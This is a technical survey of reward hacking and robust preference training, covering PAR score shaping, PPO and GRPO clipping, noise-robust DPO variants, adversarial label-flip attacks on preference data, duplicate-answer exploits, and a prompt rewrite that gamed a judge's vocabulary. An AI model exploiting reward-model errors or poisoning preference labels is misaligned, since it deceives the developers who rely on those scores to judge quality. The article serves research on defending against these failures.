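In the first experiments, the researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 prompts. Capping the scores at a fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking, and so did a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model. They then compared PAR with other methods. The table shows how often the judge, DeepSeek-V3, chose the trained model's answers over those from the model before reinforcement learning, after correcting for answer length.

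| Method | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Scores clipped at one standard deviation from the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Standardized scores | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Averaged weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Scores rescaled between lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping failed even though it also bounds the scores. It may have failed because its limits depend on the mean and standard deviation, which rise as the model finds answers with higher scores. PAR instead compares each answer with one from the reference model, which does not change during training. But moving limits cannot be the whole explanation, since rescaling scores between their lowest and highest values worked nearly as well as PAR.

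The difference became clearer over a second pass through the data, when win rates fell for the rescaled scores and the averaged reward models but stayed high for PAR. A single reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten. A sigmoid without the subtraction did much worse, and one that started flat and then rose suddenly led to reward hacking later in training.

Fu and colleagues also found that the sigmoid's output matched the judge's win rate fairly well up to about 0.8, but was a poor guide to quality above that.

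On a second collection of prompts, they compared PAR only with raw scores. With PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate eventually fell to zero when trained on raw scores, while training with PAR remained stable. Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed with raw scores but kept a win rate above 60% with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base did about equally well with both. GPT-5-nano judged these comparisons. In a sample of 200, it preferred the trained model 68.5% of the time, and two of the researchers preferred it 70.0% and 71.5% of the time.

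The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. For Llama, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. For Qwen, raw scores did slightly better than PAR, 84% to 81%. The researchers think this supports their view that much of PAR's benefit comes from a more stable critic. They also note that PAR does little to improve the best result reached during training and mainly gives developers more time to stop before quality declines.

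### What a bounded score does to exponential weights

Training with the usual KL penalty aims at exponential weights, so a ceiling on the score also sets a density-ratio cap. For PAR, the cap follows from the symmetry of the sigmoid. If one answer's lead over another gives 0.9, the reverse comparison gives 0.1. When both answers come from the reference model, the shaped score therefore averages exactly ½. The average of exponentials is never below the exponential of the average, so the total Z that divides the weights is at least e^(1/(2λ)). No single weight can exceed e^(1/λ), which leaves

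$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \le e^{1/(2\lambda)}$$

At λ = 1, training can make an answer at most 1.65 times as likely. At λ = 0.1, the cap is 148 times. Fu and colleagues used 0.005 by default, which puts the cap above 10⁴³, far too high to protect the model if training continues until it reaches the optimum.

A bounded score prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues found with heavy-tailed scores, in which rare extreme answers raise the average score while adding little to the penalty. With PAR, an extreme answer given once in 1,500 times can raise the average by at most 1/1,500, so the model can gain much from overrated answers only by giving them often, which the penalty can discourage.

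### Fitting the limit to the spread

How well compression works depends on the spread of honest scores. The table shows the limit each rule approaches as one of 16 scores grows. The sigmoid row assumes GRPO on the shaped scores and a reference answer of average quality. The last two columns use the spread Li and colleagues measured.

| Rule | False answer's advantage, spread 1 | Honest differences kept, spread 1 | False answer's advantage, spread 0.165 | Honest differences kept, spread 0.165 |
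|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.9 | 0% | 3.9 | 0% |
| GRPO without the division | no limit | 100% | no limit | 100% |
| MC-GRPO | no limit | nearly all | no limit | nearly all |
| Robust center, ordinary scale | 4.0 | 0% | 4.0 | 0% |
| Compressed distances, κ = 1 | 1.6 | 95% | 3.4 | 54% |
| Sigmoid, then GRPO | 2.0 | 89% | 3.7 | 32% |

When honest scores are close together, a limit of 1 still leaves the false answer far from them. Reducing κ to match the spread would restore the better figures in the first two columns. But the limit also shrinks the lead of an excellent answer. At a spread of 1 with κ = 1, an answer three points above the center gets only about 1.3 times the advantage of an answer one point above it.

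No setting of κ helps much when a judge only marks answers right or wrong. If the judge wrongly accepts one of 16 answers and rejects the rest, compression shrinks the gap between that answer's score and the others, but dividing by the group's standard deviation widens it again. The wrongly accepted answer still has an advantage of nearly 4.

### What PPO's clipping limits

PPO is also known for clipping, but it clips changes in probability and not scores. Let ρ be the probability that the current model gives a token, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote the answer. PPO maximizes

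$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

ϵ is usually 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the objective stops increasing once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, and if the advantage is negative, it stops increasing once the token's probability has fallen by 20%. GRPO uses the same formula.

Clipping leaves the advantage A unchanged, so an answer with an advantage of 100 pushes the model 100 times as hard as one with an advantage of 1 until the ratio reaches its limit. The ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect if the program makes only one update per batch of answers. Clipping also cannot restore the differences between correctly scored answers that an outlier has erased.

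Clipping also doesn't cap the density ratio between the model and the reference model, because it only compares the model with its own recent version. If the same kind of false score appears in every batch, a token can become 1.2 times as likely each time, and after 38 batches it could be 1,000 times as likely as at the start.

GSPO, the method that Li and colleagues extended, clips one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Their upper limit of 1.0004 still lets a 1,000-token answer become about 1.5 times as likely before clipping takes effect. A few tokens with unusual ratios can distort this mean, so the ratio side of RoVR-GSPO replaces it with a robust average. When Li and colleagues disturbed 20% of an answer's tokens, the robust average moved 87% less than the ordinary one. The robust average protects the update from unusual probabilities, but it does not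 correct a false score.

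## Can training on human comparisons ignore wrong labels?

Training can largely ignore a wrong label once the model has learned enough to contradict it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard way to train on comparisons without a reward model, gives such labels the most weight, though that weight is bounded. Hölder-DPO, a 2025 variant, lets the weight fall back to zero, and it beat older methods when researchers reversed up to 40% of the labels at random. Its main drawback is that it discounts correct labels just as heavily as wrong ones when they contradict the model.

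### Training on pairs of answers

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. It builds on the earlier formula for the optimum of KL-penalized training, in which the term λ log Z is the same for every answer to a prompt. This term cancels in the difference between two scores, which leaves the margin:

$$g = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

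Here y_w is the answer the label marks as better, and y_l is the other one. Under the model, a label with margin g has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and DPO minimizes the average of −log p.

Each pair pushes the model toward y_w and away from y_l with a weight of 1 − p. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5. The weight then falls toward 0 for labels that agree with the model and rises toward 1 for labels that contradict it, reaching 0.73 at a margin of −1 and 0.99 at −5.

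Giving more weight to labels the model disagrees with is sensible if all labels are right, because the model learns most from its own mistakes. But it also gives a wrong label the most influence when the model strongly prefers the right answer. If the model prefers the right answer by a margin of 5, a wrong label on that pair has about 148 times as much influence as a correct one.

### Which variants limit a wrong label?

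In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) treat wrong labels as contamination. A share ε of the pairs, less than half, comes from a distribution in which the two answers are swapped. Unlike the wrong readings in the earlier examples, a label cannot itself be extreme, because it has only two possible values, but the margin can.

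For a loss L, the influence of the wrong pairs on the model's parameters is

$$IF = -H^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\left[\nabla L\right]$$

H is the average curvature of the loss on correct data, so wrong pairs do not affect it. The gradient ∇L is the pair's weight times a direction, which the researchers assume has bounded length. A method is therefore redescending if the weight goes to zero as the margin goes to minus infinity.

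| Method | Change from DPO | Weight of a wrong label in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 1 |
| IPO | aims for a fixed margin, with a squared penalty | no limit |
| Conservative DPO | assumes that each label is wrong with probability c | 1 − c |
| Robust DPO | rescales the loss so that random errors cancel on average | (1 − c)/(1 − 2c) |
| Dr. DPO | gives less weight to pairs with a high loss | 1, according to Fujisawa and colleagues |

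By this analysis, IPO has unbounded influence, the other four have bounded influence, and none is redescending. With c = 0.25, the weight on a confidently contradicted label approaches 0.75 for conservative DPO and 1.5 for robust DPO, so robust DPO gives such a label more weight than DPO does.

The result for Dr. DPO appears to be wrong. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, define its loss as −β′ log of the average of p^(1/β′), where β′ is a setting. Differentiating this gives each pair a weight of

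$$\frac{p^{1/\beta'}\,(1-p)}{\text{average of } p^{1/\beta'} \text{ over all pairs}}$$

When the denominator is averaged over all pairs, the correct pairs keep it above zero. As p approaches zero for a wrong label, the numerator approaches zero, so the ratio does too, and Dr. DPO is redescending. The proof by Fujisawa and colleagues averages the denominator over only the wrong pairs, so the numerator and denominator shrink together and the ratio does not approach zero.

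### How Hölder-DPO shrinks the weight

Minimizing −log p amounts to minimizing the KL divergence between the labels and the model. The logarithm makes the loss on a single wrong label grow without limit as p approaches zero. Hölder divergences are a family of alternatives that use powers instead. Fujisawa and colleagues choose one member of this family, the density-power divergence, which leads to the loss

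$$-(1+\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[p^{\gamma}\right] + \gamma \int p^{1+\gamma}\, ds$$

The integral runs over all possible pairs s, and γ sets how strongly the method discounts unlikely labels. Only the first term depends on the observed labels. Its gradient gives each pair a weight proportional to

$$p^{\gamma}(1-p)$$

This is DPO's weight times a new factor, p^γ, which is close to zero for a label that is very unlikely under the model. The paper's main theorem shows that a wrong label's influence is proportional to this weight, so the influence falls to zero as the margin decreases. Dr. DPO has the same weight, up to a constant, when γ = 1/β′. Wu and colleagues mention β′ = 0.5 as one of the settings, which corresponds to Fujisawa and colleagues' default of γ = 2.

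A program cannot compute the integral, so it uses the average of p^(1+γ) over the training pairs instead. This substitution makes the second term depend on the observed labels too, and it multiplies the weight by another factor of 1 − p. The table shows the weights for γ = 2, omitting a constant factor that only changes the size of the training steps.

| Margin | DPO | Hölder-DPO in the theorem | Hölder-DPO as trained |
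|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.039 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |

In the last column, margins of 5 and −5 have equal weights, so a wrong label pulls exactly as hard as a correct label on the same pair. The loss for one label is −3p² + 2p³, and the losses for the two possible labels of a pair always add up to −1. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, the average loss is therefore

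$$(1-2\varepsilon) \times \text{loss with correct labels} \;-\; \varepsilon$$

Random errors weaken the training signal but don't move the optimum, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. This symmetry holds only for γ = 2. It may explain good results with 40% wrong labels better than the influence function, which describes the effect of slight contamination.

For cases where many labels are wrong, Fujisawa and colleagues instead assume that the model can represent the correct preferences exactly and that it then gives wrong labels a very low probability. The second assumption fails for close comparisons. At a margin of −1, a wrong label still has a probability of 27%, and its weight in the theorem is more than a third of a correct label's.

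### Estimating the share of wrong labels

Hölder-DPO also estimates how many labels are wrong. If wrong labels hardly affect the loss, the model is in effect fitting only the correct share of the data. The researchers therefore multiply p by a scale ξ and solve for the ξ that fits best. In its simple form, the solution is never below 1, which would mean that no label is ever wrong, so they rescale it by the average of p:

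$$\hat\xi = \bar p\; \frac{\sum_i p_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_i p_i^{1+\gamma}}, \qquad \hat\varepsilon = 1 - \hat\xi$$

The program then flags that share of the pairs, starting with the lowest p. The estimate is exact if p is 1 for every correct label and 0 for every wrong one.

In other cases, the formula partly measures how uneven the model's confidence is. Suppose all labels are correct, but half of the pairs are toss-ups with p = 0.5 and the rest have p = 0.95. With γ = 2, the formula gives an estimate of 15% wrong labels. If every p were 0.5, the estimate would be zero, however many labels were wrong.

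Any method is also limited in how well it can detect wrong labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a test that is given the true margin and one label, which is equally likely to be correct or reversed. The best such test is wrong 27% of the time at a margin of 1 and 0.7% of the time at a margin of 5. Finding every reversed label among 20,000 pairs would take margins of roughly 10. They also note that Hölder-DPO's theory limits the effect of outliers but does not guarantee that the method correctly identifies which comparisons are wrong.

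### Tests with reversed labels

In their first experiment, Fujisawa and colleagues trained GPT2-large, an older language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier's scores as the measure of true quality. They removed pairs with nearly equal scores, which left 10,000 for training, and reversed between 10% and 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO had the highest average quality at every level of reversal. The table shows how γ affected the results with 40% of labels reversed. The last column follows from the two before it.

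| γ | Average quality | Estimated share wrong | Flagged labels that were wrong | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

With the default γ = 2, the method missed almost half of the wrong labels, but the trained model did nearly as well as with the best setting. A developer who does not know the true share of wrong labels cannot tell which γ estimates it correctly.

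Detection was almost perfect in a second test, on 42,500 dialogue pairs. But the preferred answers there came from GPT-4, so a reversed label may have been unusually easy to recognize. A third test used multilingual conversations, larger models and 40% reversed labels. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the data set's preferred answer at the following rates:

| | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
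|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

### What did it flag in real data?

The researchers also applied Hölder-DPO to Anthropic HH, a widely used collection of human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, without reversing any labels. It estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong, in line with earlier reports of inconsistent labels. Removing the flagged pairs raised the win rate of every training method they tried. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the full data, so the method may be more useful as a filter than as a training loss.

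However, the two flagged pairs printed in the paper may not be errors. In one, a person asks how to snort cocaine, and in the other, where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's things. The annotators rejected the more informative answer both times. Fujisawa and colleagues call these labels reversed because the rejected answers are more helpful, but the annotators may well have preferred less help with a harmful request. Removing many such pairs could make a model less likely to learn that people want it to hold back in these cases.

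### Surprising labels and minority views

A correct label can contradict the model because the model is wrong. Suppose most of the training data favors long answers, but a few labels correctly favor a short one. If the margin on those pairs reaches −5, each has about 1/1,400 of the weight of a pair with a margin of zero. DPO would give them nearly full weight and correct the model. Under Hölder-DPO, these pairs affect the model mainly early in training, before the majority of the data has pushed their margins far below zero.

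Disagreement between people causes a similar problem. If 60% of people prefer the first of two answers, DPO trains the model toward a probability of 0.6. Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 keeps pushing that probability toward 1, because a 40% minority and a 40% error rate look identical in the data. With γ = 1, the target would again be 0.6, but this was the least effective setting in the film review test.

Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic language or following instructions, but potentially harmful when a model helps people form opinions or deliberate. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median over labelers, which has a similar drawback. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the opposite approach and trains for the worst case among a range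 of possible preferences. It also notes that ordinary DPO already favors the answer that most of the training population prefers.

### Reversing labels instead of ignoring them

Several later methods try to correct suspicious labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models a separate error probability for each pair, whereas conservative DPO uses one for all pairs. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each label as a mixture of correct, reversed and tied, in proportions that depend on the margin, so a label that the margin strongly contradicts pulls the model in the opposite direction. Across 57 combinations of data, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO on average, and the next-best method won 55.5%. The main comparison did not include Hölder-DPO.

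Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each label a reliability from 0 (reversed) to 1 (trusted), and a pair whose label is rated ½ has no effect. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 pairs. The table shows win rates against DPO trained without reversed labels.

| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
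| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO flagged only 30 to 31% of the reversed labels, along with 11 to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over reversed and unreversed labels, yet did equally well. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified which labels are wrong. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were reversed, so part of their advantage must come from something else, such as handling errors already in the data or overfitting less.

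These experiments reversed labels at random, but an attacker would reverse the ones that do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies this case for models whose scores are weighted sums of known features. In these models, reversing a label changes the gradient by a fixed amount, proportional to the difference between the two answers' features. The method removes the K pairs with the largest differences before training, without judging whether any label is wrong. The attacker can still reverse labels on the remaining pairs, but each reversal does limited damage. The developer has to guess an upper limit on the number of reversed labels, and loses K informative pairs even if nobody attacked.

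## When does a rule with bounded influence still fail?

A rule with bounded influence can still fail if false scores are common, if developers apply it repeatedly, or if the errors are too small to look like outliers. Merging duplicates can limit the damage from repeated answers, and measuring every cap against the original model stops false scores from multiplying over time. Limiting scores does not remove a small bias that affects many answers, so developers also have to examine the answers themselves. The caution method of 2026 does this by lowering the scores of unusual answers, including good ones.

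### One mistake in many copies

With a density-ratio cap of 4, the rule can select an overrated answer every time once such answers make up a quarter of the candidates. A single mistake can account for that quarter if many candidates are versions of the same answer. If 21 of 100 candidates are copies of one overrated answer, a random pick from the top 25 returns it 84% of the time.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 15 language models, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the paper's 12 topics. If a reward model overrated river metaphors, a rule with any cap above about 1.24 (1/0.805) could return nothing else.

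Merging copies before selection would help in the example with 21 copies: 80 different candidates would remain, and a pick from the top 20 would return the overrated one only 5% of the time. However, merging also discards information about how often the reference model writes each answer, which the cap depends on. Suppose instead that 81 of 100 drafts are versions of one sound answer, 18 are other sound answers and one is overrated. Without merging, a pick from the top quarter returns the overrated draft at most 4% of the time. After merging, only 20 candidates remain, and the figure rises to 20%.

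Merging duplicates is safer for candidates from outside the reference model than for the model's own drafts. If an outsider submits 21 copies of an answer, merging them removes the extra chances of being selected without changing the frequencies of the model's drafts. For questions with short final answers, merging the model's drafts would also remove the votes that methods like Majority-of-the-Bests count.

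### Recognizing near-copies

Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, propose a gentler method, which keeps every candidate but divides its weight by the size of its crowd:

$$P(i) \propto \frac{w(r_i)}{c_i}$$

The crowd size c_i is the sum of candidate i's similarities to the other candidates, ignoring those below a threshold, plus 1 for the candidate itself. Four exact copies each have a crowd size of 4, so together they weigh as much as one candidate. In the earlier example with weights clipped at 4, four false candidates among 16 held 57% of the weight. If they were copies of one answer, dividing each weight by its crowd size would reduce their share to 25%.

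Ahmmed and Tuhin tested the correction on models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the possible reasons for a customer's message. Adding five paraphrases of one wrong option lowered a small model's accuracy from 96% to 57%, and the correction raised it to 74%. This model scores each option separately, so exact copies could not have changed which option came first. The paraphrases must have lowered accuracy because their scores differed slightly, which gave the wrong option more chances to score too high. The correction did not help a model that reads all the options together, because the paraphrases had already distorted its scores.

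Both merging and crowd sizes depend on a good measure of similarity. One model's raw embeddings had an average similarity of 0.98 between paraphrases, but also 0.80 between different options. Subtracting the average of each question's options made the measure worse. Six of the nine options were versions of one another and dominated that average, so their similarity fell to 0.19. Subtracting the average of a separate, fixed collection worked better, with similarities of 0.93 for paraphrases and 0.46 for different options.

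Full answers to the same prompt are harder to separate. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. A program that merged every pair above that level would discard many original answers.

Near-copies can also distort the reward model itself. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that a standard way of training on comparisons ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and people are evenly split between A and C. A's average win rate is 55% and B's is 50%. If the data contain three nearly identical versions of C, A's average falls to 52.5% and B's rises to 55%, so B ranks above A even though people's preferences haven't changed.

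Procaccia and colleagues prove that giving less weight to answers that resemble others prevents large changes of this kind. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), developers can often merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to handle.

### Selection over several rounds

Developers often train a model on its own selected answers and then repeat the process with the new model. If each round has a density-ratio cap of M relative to the previous round's model, the share of overrated answers after T rounds can reach

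$$\min(1,\; M^T \varepsilon)$$

where ε is their share at the start. The table shows the worst case for M = 4 and a starting share of 0.1%, assuming that each new model reproduces its training data exactly. In the middle column, half of the training data in every round comes from the original model.

| Round | Cap against the previous model | Same cap, half original data | Cap against the original model |
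|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.25% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.55% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 1.15% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 26% | 2.35% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 4.75% | 0.4% |

Best-of-N compounds in the same way. Four rounds of Best-of-4 have the same effect as one round of Best-of-256, which returns an overrated answer 23% of the time if those answers outscore all others. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on selected outputs concentrates it on the highest-scoring kinds of output, until the scores of its outputs hardly vary.

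Mixing in original data stops the growth only if selected data makes up less than 1/M of the total. With M = 4 and 20% selected data, the share of overrated answers levels off at 0.4%.

A cap measured against the original model holds for any number of rounds, but it limits the total improvement. If scores are accurate and follow a bell curve, four rounds of picking from the top quarter raise the average score by 2.97 standard deviations. A cap of 4 against the original model limits the total increase over those rounds to 1.27 standard deviations.

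Another response is to retrain the reward model on people's judgments of the newest answers to correct its mistakes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a small language model, using a larger reward model instead of people to judge the answers. Reward hacking generally decreased from round to round, especially when each new reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far, but some remained after four rounds under every design.

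Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, although it limited how far training could go. Runs that continued from later models often failed to recover from early reward hacking. In those runs, the KL penalty was based on the distance from each round's starting model, so it did not limit the total distance from the original model.

### Linked decisions

The same multiplication occurs within a single task if a program selects at every step. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and the reference model would continue the plan a quarter of the time at each step. It would complete the plan about once in a million attempts. If the reward model overrates every step of the plan, a program that picks from the top-scoring quarter at each step will complete it every time. A cap of M per decision becomes a cap of M^T over T decisions, which is 4¹⁰ here.

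The probability of a harm that needs only one bad step grows much more slowly. If 0.1% of the options at each step are harmful and overrated, the chance of choosing at least one of them over ten steps rises from 1.0% to 3.9%.

Keeping the total cap at 4 over ten steps limits each step to a cap of 1.15, which means discarding only the lowest 13% of options. Generating complete sequences and selecting among those instead keeps the cap at M however long the sequences are, but the program has to finish many poor attempts that selection at each step would have abandoned early.

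### Biases that no cap removes

If a ruler makes every measurement 0.3 too long, the mean, the median and every redescending estimate are also 0.3 too long. Robust statistics protects against a minority of values that differ from the rest, so it doesn't correct an error that all the values share.

Wahi points out that adding the same constant to every score does not harm selection, because the order of the candidates stays the same. The harmful biases favor some candidates over others. Suppose half of all drafts have a feature unrelated to quality, and the reward model adds half a standard deviation to their scores. None of these scores looks extreme, but a draft picked from the top quarter has the feature 66% of the time. After four rounds of such selection, the figure is 82%.

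Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of bias in a training experiment in *Discretizing Reward Models*. They built reward models from comparisons that mostly favored following instructions, but 10% or 20% of them favored hedged language such as "possibly" and "maybe". With 20%, the language model first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well with 10% but failed badly with 20%.

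One remedy treats small differences between scores as ties. The method scores each answer several times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units each time, to estimate how uncertain each score is. It then groups answers whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other and gives the groups whole-number scores in order.

In training with four established reward models, this improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made none significantly worse. But each setting had only three runs, and their results sometimes varied very widely. In one comparison, average accuracy on math problems fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run collapsed.

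Grouping close scores into ties also hides real differences. With one reward model, grouping raised the rate at which equally good answers counted as equal from 41% to 79%, but lowered the rate at which good answers beat bad ones from 97% to 83%. Grouping also does not remove a bias larger than the chosen distance. If seven of eight answers tie and the eighth has a falsely high score, GRPO still gives that answer the largest possible advantage, 2.6.

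### Weights, selection and prompts

A developer can also raise scores by having a program rewrite the prompt, test each version and keep those that score higher. Wahi compares this with training a model's weights and with selecting among its answers, using the earlier example of a model that can write only five answers. Wahi represents training by exponential weighting, and prompt changes by a family of distributions that can shift probability up or down a single fixed scale of the answers, and only by a limited amount.

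The table shows average true quality under strong optimization for the two scoring errors described earlier, one favoring a rare, poor answer and the other favoring the worst answer, which is also the most common.

| | Rare answer overrated | Common answer overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Training (temperature 0.05) | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-N, very large N | 0.10 | 0.00 |
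| Limited prompt changes | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The limits on the prompt give almost no protection against an overrated answer that is already common. They do protect against a rare one, because the prompt cannot make it common enough to matter.

Distance from the original model is therefore an unreliable measure of how much the reward model will overestimate the answers. In another of Wahi's examples, a model writes three worthless answers equally often, and the reward model gives one of them a score of 1. Raising that answer's probability from 33% to 40% requires a KL divergence of only 0.013 and increases the average overestimate. Moving probability to another answer instead lowers the overestimate to 0.15, even though the divergence is much larger, at 0.28.

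These are calculations, not experiments with language models, but Wahi also describes a case from practice. A rewritten prompt raised the share of explanations a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Limiting the length of each edit would not reliably prevent this, since one line can substantially change a model's behavior and many small edits add up.

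Combining a new prompt with Best-of-N multiplies their effects. If the prompt makes an overrated answer ten times as common, from 0.1% to 1% of drafts, Best-of-16 returns it up to 15% of the time instead of 1.6%. Selection still makes the answer at most 16 times as likely as in a single draft from the prompted model, but almost 150 times as likely as in a single draft from the original prompt. Training on the selected answers would then make the change permanent. Wahi therefore recommends testing the whole system, even if each part has passed its own tests.

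### Judging the answer as well as its score

The methods so far use the score, its rank or its similarity to other scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* adds information about the answer itself. Its premise is that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

The method takes the internal representation T(y) that the first ten layers of the reward model compute for an answer y. A second, smaller network P learns to predict this representation from ordinary answers by the reference model, without any quality ratings. Its predictions are accurate for familiar kinds of answer and poor for unusual ones, so the program subtracts the prediction error from the score:

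$$r_{\text{cautious}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda\, \lVert P(y) - T(y) \rVert^2$$

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program then returns the candidate with the highest corrected score. The name reverses "curiosity", a technique that rewards a learning system for finding situations it cannot yet predict.

If a misleading feature raises the score in proportion to its size x, and the prediction error is also proportional to x, the net gain has the form ax − λx². It peaks at x = a/(2λ) and becomes negative beyond x = a/λ. The penalty is therefore redescending in this simple case, but moderate distortions still produce a net gain.

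The paper's theory assumes that answers vary in many directions, only a few of which matter for quality. The reward model scores those few correctly and the others incorrectly. If the relevant and misleading parts of the score vary equally, Best-of-N loses 29% of the quality that perfect selection would achieve, however large N is. With a suitable penalty, this loss approaches zero as N grows.

In this theory, quality under Best-of-N still rises with N, so the theory does not capture the failure that motivates the method. It also assumes that the predictor learns only from answers without misleading variation, but the reference model's drafts contain such variation.

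In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B generated up to 512 answers to each question, and an OpenAssistant reward model scored them. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, so MATH-500 and the reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard also tested whether it worked on unfamiliar questions. The table shows accuracy at N = 512 answers, with the best accuracy at any N in parentheses.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
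|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two datasets, the best method ignored the reward model's score and chose the most familiar answer. The reward model was apparently so unreliable there that any use of its scores did harm. Caution needs no extra candidates, but both the predictor and the reward model have to process each one.

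Accuracy depended on which representation the predictor learned to imitate. When it imitated a random network's instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. A more elaborate predictor did slightly worse than a simple one because it also learned to predict unusual answers.

### What caution penalizes wrongly

The penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is, so it can count against correct answers that are unfamiliar. An answer with a new method of proof, an uncommon writing style or a rare but important warning could lose to a routine one. The experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem because most of the questions have standard solutions.

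Part of the gain came from formatting. Many answers to easy problems contained the right number but not in the required format, and the penalty filtered these out. The long wrong answer described earlier, which ignored the required format, fell from first among 1,000 candidates to 996th. In another example, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. A simple format check might have produced some of the same gain without penalizing unusual reasoning.

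Mistakes that are common in the drafts get little or no penalty. If most drafts share a misconception, the predictor learns to predict it, and caution penalizes those drafts less than an unusual one that is right. Caution also would not correct a reward model that overrates river metaphors, since four out of five drafts contain one.
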